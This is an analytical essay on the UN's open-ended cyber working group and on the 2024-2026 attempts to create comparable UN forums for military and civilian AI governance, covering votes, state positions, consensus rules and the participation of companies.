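After seven years of open negotiation, the only norms are still the eleven from 2015. Several specialists interviewed for Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG’s legacy* (2025), shortly before the second OEWG ended, were unimpressed. Martin Xie of Huawei says that geopolitical tension often led states to reaffirm old norms instead of creating new ones. Nemanja Malisevic of Microsoft, which had itself been vetoed, sees few results that materially improve cybersecurity and partly blames the consensus rule. Katherine Getao, a researcher at DiploFoundation, values the wider participation but finds that it made the documents longer and less coherent than those of the expert groups.

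This evidence makes a weak case against open membership. One can argue from it that the norms of 2015 remain the high point of the talks, but the last closed group did not add a norm in 2021 either.

The other view is based on changes in who takes part and what participants can do. Christina Rupp of the think tank Interface says the OEWG gave smaller delegations a platform, encouraged coalitions across regions and built confidence by keeping states in discussion. Eugene Tan of RSIS points out that most states resisted attempts to roll back earlier commitments, an achievement that is easy to overlook because nothing visible changed. Getao also credits the talks with stimulating regional work in Africa, including joint training.

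Despite his criticism, Malisevic names one result that a small expert group could not have delivered. More than 30 countries, along with the African Union and the EU, submitted formal positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. Each government has to write its own position and is more likely to do so if it can take part in the discussion. The positions show other states where the disagreements lie, though they do not settle them.

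The practical measures are fewer. The contact directory is in use. States also agreed in 2025 to build an online portal where governments can find help with cybersecurity. The secretariat was still developing it in July 2026, with funding from India because the UN is short of money. These are modest results for eleven week-long sessions, but the directory goes further than the earlier expert groups could, since they could only recommend such measures.

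Making the forum permanent may not speed this up. The OEWG reached many of its compromises because a session or mandate was about to end, and EU Cyber Direct doubts that a review conference several years away will put the same pressure on negotiators. It also expects inequalities between delegations to accumulate where the process does not correct them.

### Whether states behave differently

None of the six specialists in Digital Watch's collection points to a government that stopped or avoided a cyber operation because of the norms. Getao says it "remains to be seen" whether the discussions have tempered any conflict. Three kinds of evidence are available in the forum itself, and all are weak.

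On 13 July 2026 the EU said the FSB was responsible for infiltrating government networks and sabotaging critical infrastructure. Russia told the plenary that Ukraine attacks Russian civilian infrastructure and that NATO members support attacks on Russian information systems. If either is right, governments that joined the consensus on the norms are violating them. But states choose which accusations to publish, seldom accuse allies, and may keep the supporting intelligence secret. Accusations also cover only alleged breaches, and an intelligence service that drops a plan to attack a hospital leaves no public trace. Even a long list of incidents therefore cannot show that the norms had no effect.

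Governments also report on themselves. At the July plenary, Kiribati described its national cybersecurity strategy, and Montenegro said it had strengthened its defences and aligned its laws with EU rules. Such reports mostly concern the norm on protecting one's own infrastructure. They give little evidence of whether a state refrains from attacking anyone else's, and it is often unclear whether the norm prompted the changes they describe. Montenegro, for example, is seeking EU membership and would have had to change its laws anyway.

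Finally, delegates cited damaging incidents, such as ransomware attacks in Ireland in 2021 and Tonga in 2023. Criminals usually carry out such attacks, so an attack tests the norms on state conduct only if a government took part, knowingly let the criminals use its territory, or ignored an appropriate request for help.

The checklist that Russia and Iran blocked in 2025 would have given governments a common set of steps to report on. Governments would still have reported on themselves, but other states could have compared the reports from year to year.

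## Attempts to build an equivalent for AI, 2024–2026

The cyber talks already cover AI, but mainly as a means of attacking or defending computer systems. In paragraph 26 of their 2025 final report, states agreed that technologies are neutral in themselves and that AI could create both weaknesses and security solutions. They noted that large language models have made attacks easier, for instance through AI-generated malware. They also wanted AI systems and their training data to be secure. They recommended continuing to discuss threats and agreed on no norm specific to AI.

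At the July 2026 plenary, France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that called AI a force multiplier for attackers. It speeds up the search for vulnerabilities, makes phishing more convincing and helps attackers with few resources. UNIDIR also records a request that the forum avoid duplicating other UN talks on the impact and governance of AI.

The existing cyber norms cover some uses of AI without mentioning it. If state A's intelligence service used AI to write software that locked state B's hospital records, the norm on critical infrastructure would still apply. If A's army used AI to choose targets for an air strike, the norms would not apply, because an air strike is not a cyber operation.

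### The military track

For years, governments discussed military AI mostly in the form of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They held these discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The General Assembly's newer heading, "AI in the military domain", also covers software that advises people. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces identify targets in Iran earlier in 2026.

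The Netherlands and South Korea brought this wider subject to the First Committee. In resolution 79/239 of 2024, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. In resolution 80/58 of December 2025, it arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on the report and possible next steps. South Korea described a "step by step process" in the 2025 committee debate, according to a United Nations transcript.

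The Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but now saw a risk of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Three days of talks could not create such a regime, so the United States was objecting to what the talks might lead to. It had similar fears about a legal group in the cyber forum.

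It stayed away from the exchanges of 15–17 June 2026. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary information sharing.

Accounts of the meeting differ in emphasis. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, most states wanted a new universal process at the UN, and many saw an OEWG as the obvious choice. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, found general agreement to have further exchanges but no consensus on where the conversation should go next. Both can be right, because a majority may favour a working group while a few states object or want to wait. Neither paper gives a count, and *AI in the Military Domain* recommends an OEWG, so its account may give more weight to supporters of that option. Joris and her co-authors work for human-rights organisations and were more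 concerned with what the meeting had left out.

Russia attended despite its vote. It said it could accept a dialogue based on consensus, inclusivity and the participation of all the major powers, and suggested holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body of all member states that works by consensus. The suggestion was awkward because the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there earlier in 2026, leaving the commission to meet only informally about its working methods. Just Security calls the suggestion "perhaps mischievous". This is an inference, but Russia's conditions also seem convenient for it, because as long as the United States refuses to take part, Russia can say that a new forum lacks a major power.

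China voted for resolution 80/58, went to Geneva and supported a new UN process. It says it favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but it abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution about them. Just Security expects it to be cautious about limits on its military advantages.

These positions do not match the camps in the cyber talks, so a government's record in one forum is a poor guide to its position in the other. Russia has long wanted the option of a binding cyber treaty, but Klare reports that in Geneva it was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures on military AI. China usually sides with Russia on cyber procedure, but voted differently here.

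The sponsors also had a timing problem because the First Committee would meet in October, before the parties to the weapons convention decided in November whether to continue their own talks. A working group created in October might duplicate those talks, but waiting for the decision might delay the group by a year.

By early November the sponsors had won approval for their resolution for the third year running, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The vote was probably in the First Committee, since the full Assembly normally takes up the committee's texts in December. The announcement lists "structured dialogue" as a keyword, which suggests more organised talks rather than a group with a mandate to negotiate norms.

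On 21 November, the 128 states at the conference on autonomous weapons agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, as The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the agreement, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that states left open whether future measures would be binding.

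### The civilian track and the vote of November 2026

In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

The Assembly had already created two bodies for civilian AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil-society groups. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Neither body negotiates norms, so even together they are not equivalent to the OEWG.

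Russia then took a draft on AI governance to the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). It affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, and addresses support for the panel and the dialogue. It also says that human rights must be respected throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

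The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN's press release of 25 November, as cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant gives 42 abstentions. The higher figure is also more consistent with the committee's vote on sand and dust storms, because it brings the number of participating states to the same total, 183.

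Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations, and accused Western states of trying to delay important decisions. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The EU said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before states had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural.

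The vote resembles the one that launched the first OEWG in 2018. Both times Russia proposed a text about inclusion, most Western states opposed it, and it passed with a majority of the votes cast for or against. But 109 states, or 56% of the UN's membership, supported the Russian draft in committee in 2018, compared with 79 states, or 41%, in 2026. Switzerland, which had abstained on the final cyber resolution, voted against the AI draft.

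Governments had much less to gain from the new text in 2026, which may explain part of the fall. In 2018, a government without a place among the experts gained a seat in a negotiation by voting yes. By 2026, it could already attend the Global Dialogue. This is an inference, but two governments' explanations fit it. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. Cuba, however, argued that developing countries still needed a meaningful role in setting the rules.

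The American position has also changed. In 2018 the United States proposed its own UN process as an alternative to Russia's. It now rejects a UN role in AI governance more generally. The 2026 draft did not create a working group, so the dispute over it was about the UN's authority more than a choice between two forums. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

### Consensus or majority

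Just Security suggests that requiring consensus for any outcome of an AI OEWG could make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since either could block a text that crossed its red lines. The consensus rule gave opponents of the first OEWG the same reason to join.

The same consensus rule would let a leading military power block any restriction on its own AI, however many states wanted it. Supporters of majority voting can point to resolution 80/58, which 167 states supported. Under consensus, any one of its five opponents could have blocked it.

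A majority vote can produce a stronger text, but it cannot secure the agreement of the states that most need to change their behaviour. In 2025, 118 states voted for a General Assembly resolution demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. Nine voted against, including six nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The vote showed where most governments stood, but it gave the 118 supporters no commitment from those six states that they could later invoke.

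States could combine the two rules by requiring consensus for norms and allowing a majority to settle agendas, appointments and the admission of outsiders. That would protect a government from norms it rejects without letting it hold up the work. The idea is attractive because disputes over procedure took up much of the Global Mechanism's first year. The main difficulty is that procedure affects substance, so a government that expects to lose votes on who chairs a group and who may address it could refuse to join. Russia probably would, since it made consensus a condition in Geneva.

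### Whether a forum is universal without the United States

Just Security expects the current US administration to stay out of any UN process on military AI. It argues that this should not stop other states, because a forum is universal if every state can join, even if some do not.

The argument rightly distinguishes exclusion from refusal. The Netherlands launched the REAIM summits on responsible military AI in 2023, and the organisers have not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russia can therefore say that others are writing rules without it. The United States was invited to Geneva, so it cannot make that complaint. A small country also benefits from attending whether or not the United States does, because it can learn, find allies and record its position.

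But open access does not make the resulting norms universal. In the example of the hospital network, B could hold A to the norm on critical infrastructure because A had accepted it. If the United States never accepts a norm on AI targeting, other governments can criticise its conduct but cannot accuse it of breaking a commitment. Its rivals would also have an excuse to ignore the norm. As Just Security acknowledges, the absence of the United States or Russia would weaken the claim to universality.

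A government that stays away from talks run by consensus gives up its veto. The United States risked little by missing the Geneva exchanges, because they could not adopt norms. In a working group with the power to agree on norms, the other states could reach consensus without the United States. That might bring the country back, if only to block, or the country might dismiss the result as non-binding and carry on as before. The cyber talks are not a direct test of this, because no major cyber power boycotted them.

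### One track or several

States negotiating on cyber issues spent years moving from two rival groups to a forum they described as "single-track". On AI, they would start with more than two forums, which differ in membership and subject.

| Forum | Subject | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Talks under the weapons convention | Autonomous weapons | The 128 parties decide; other states and NGOs may attend |
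| Exchanges under resolution 80/58 | Military AI | All states, regional organisations, academics, civil society and industry |
| REAIM summits | Military AI | States other than Russia, companies and researchers |
| Global Dialogue | Civilian AI | All states and other participants |
| Global Mechanism | ICT security, including AI in attacks | All states; outside organisations on limited terms |

The case for merging some of these forums is mainly practical. Recent UN working groups on cyber, biological weapons and outer space have already strained delegations, and Just Security warns of "process fatigue". Separate forums also let a government answer a difficult proposal by saying it belongs in another one.

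A complete merger is unlikely. The talks on autonomous weapons have two more years to run, and the powers that like their consensus rule have little reason to abandon the talks. An AI OEWG could leave those weapons aside and work on narrower subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, which several states suggested in Geneva. A contact directory for dangerous AI incidents could be a counterpart to the cyber directory, though this example is an extrapolation and was not proposed at the meeting.

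Keeping REAIM would also have advantages. Kenya plans to host the next summit in April 2027, and companies can attend without UN accreditation. However, Russia would remain outside. Just Security suggests making a universal UN process the main forum while leaving room for the others.

### Military or civilian scope

The UN has so far divided AI between committees. The First Committee handles military uses, and the Russian draft in the Second Committee excludes them. This division is convenient for diplomats, but Joris and colleagues point out that military systems often build on general-purpose models and that companies sell to both civilian and military customers. They want military talks to draw on the principles of transparency, accountability and human rights that governments have already accepted for AI in general.

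One criticism of the Geneva exchanges is that their scope was too narrow. Delegates concentrated on how humanitarian law applies to attacks and paid less attention to whether governments had lawfully collected the data on people's faces, movements and messages used in military systems. Human-rights law applies to much of that collection, including in peacetime.

A single forum for all uses of AI could examine a model at every stage, from its training data to its use on the battlefield. But it would also bring employment, education and medicine into a negotiation about security, and governments such as the United States could more easily portray it as an attempt to control the whole technology. States limited the cyber talks to "the context of international security", so they could leave most commercial and social questions to other forums. A middle course for AI would keep a military mandate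 but let delegates examine civilian models and data where armed forces use them. This follows the logic of Joris and her co-authors' argument, although they do not propose such a mandate.

### Companies and a single state's objection

Resolution 80/58, published on UNODA's website, opened the June exchanges to industry, but most of the large technology companies in the field took no active part. Joris and her co-authors found that delegates also said little about the companies' responsibilities.

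A formal working group could add an obstacle if it copied the cyber rule that lets one state exclude an organisation such as Microsoft. Excluding companies could be a greater loss in AI talks than in cyber talks, because a few companies build the most capable models and know things about their behaviour that governments do not. If delegates were discussing how commanders use a particular company's model, its engineers could explain how often it makes mistakes, but a government that disliked the company or its home country could keep them from speaking in the formal session.

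There are ways around an objection. A government can put an engineer on its own delegation, but American companies could not rely on Washington for this if the United States stayed away. Another state could nominate the engineer to brief a technical meeting, if the new forum had the same provision for experts as the cyber thematic groups. States could also hold detailed discussions in informal meetings open to everyone, as they did in Geneva, and take decisions separately. All of these depend on governments wanting to hear from the company and the company wanting to attend.

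States can still agree on rules for a company they exclude. Joris and her co-authors want governments to regulate military suppliers, for instance by writing human-rights requirements into public contracts. Including suppliers would help delegates write workable requirements, but it would also let suppliers argue against them.

### The no-precedent clause

The cyber agreement seems to rule out any such borrowing. In paragraph 15(m) of Annex I, states agreed that the forum's "modalities" (working arrangements) "shall in no way create a precedent for any other UN process".

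The sentence ends a paragraph about how companies, NGOs and academics take part, so the most natural reading is that it covers the rules for their participation, not the whole design of the forum. A wider reading is arguable, because the sentence refers to the modalities of the Global Mechanism without limiting them. On either reading, a government cannot argue that the founders of an AI forum must accept the single-state objection because all states accepted it for cyber, but the founders can still choose the same rule.

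The clause also prevents states that want more openness from claiming that a new forum must inherit the parts of the cyber deal they like, such as the chair's duty to circulate information about objections and consult on them.

Its practical effect is probably small. The UN General Assembly's text introduces the procedure for accrediting organisations with the words "in accordance with UN practice", so a government that wants the same procedure for AI can cite that wider practice without mentioning the Global Mechanism. Diplomats also tend to reuse wording that has already been agreed. The states that drew up Annex I did this when they told the chair to consult outsiders by "building on the practice of the previous OEWG".
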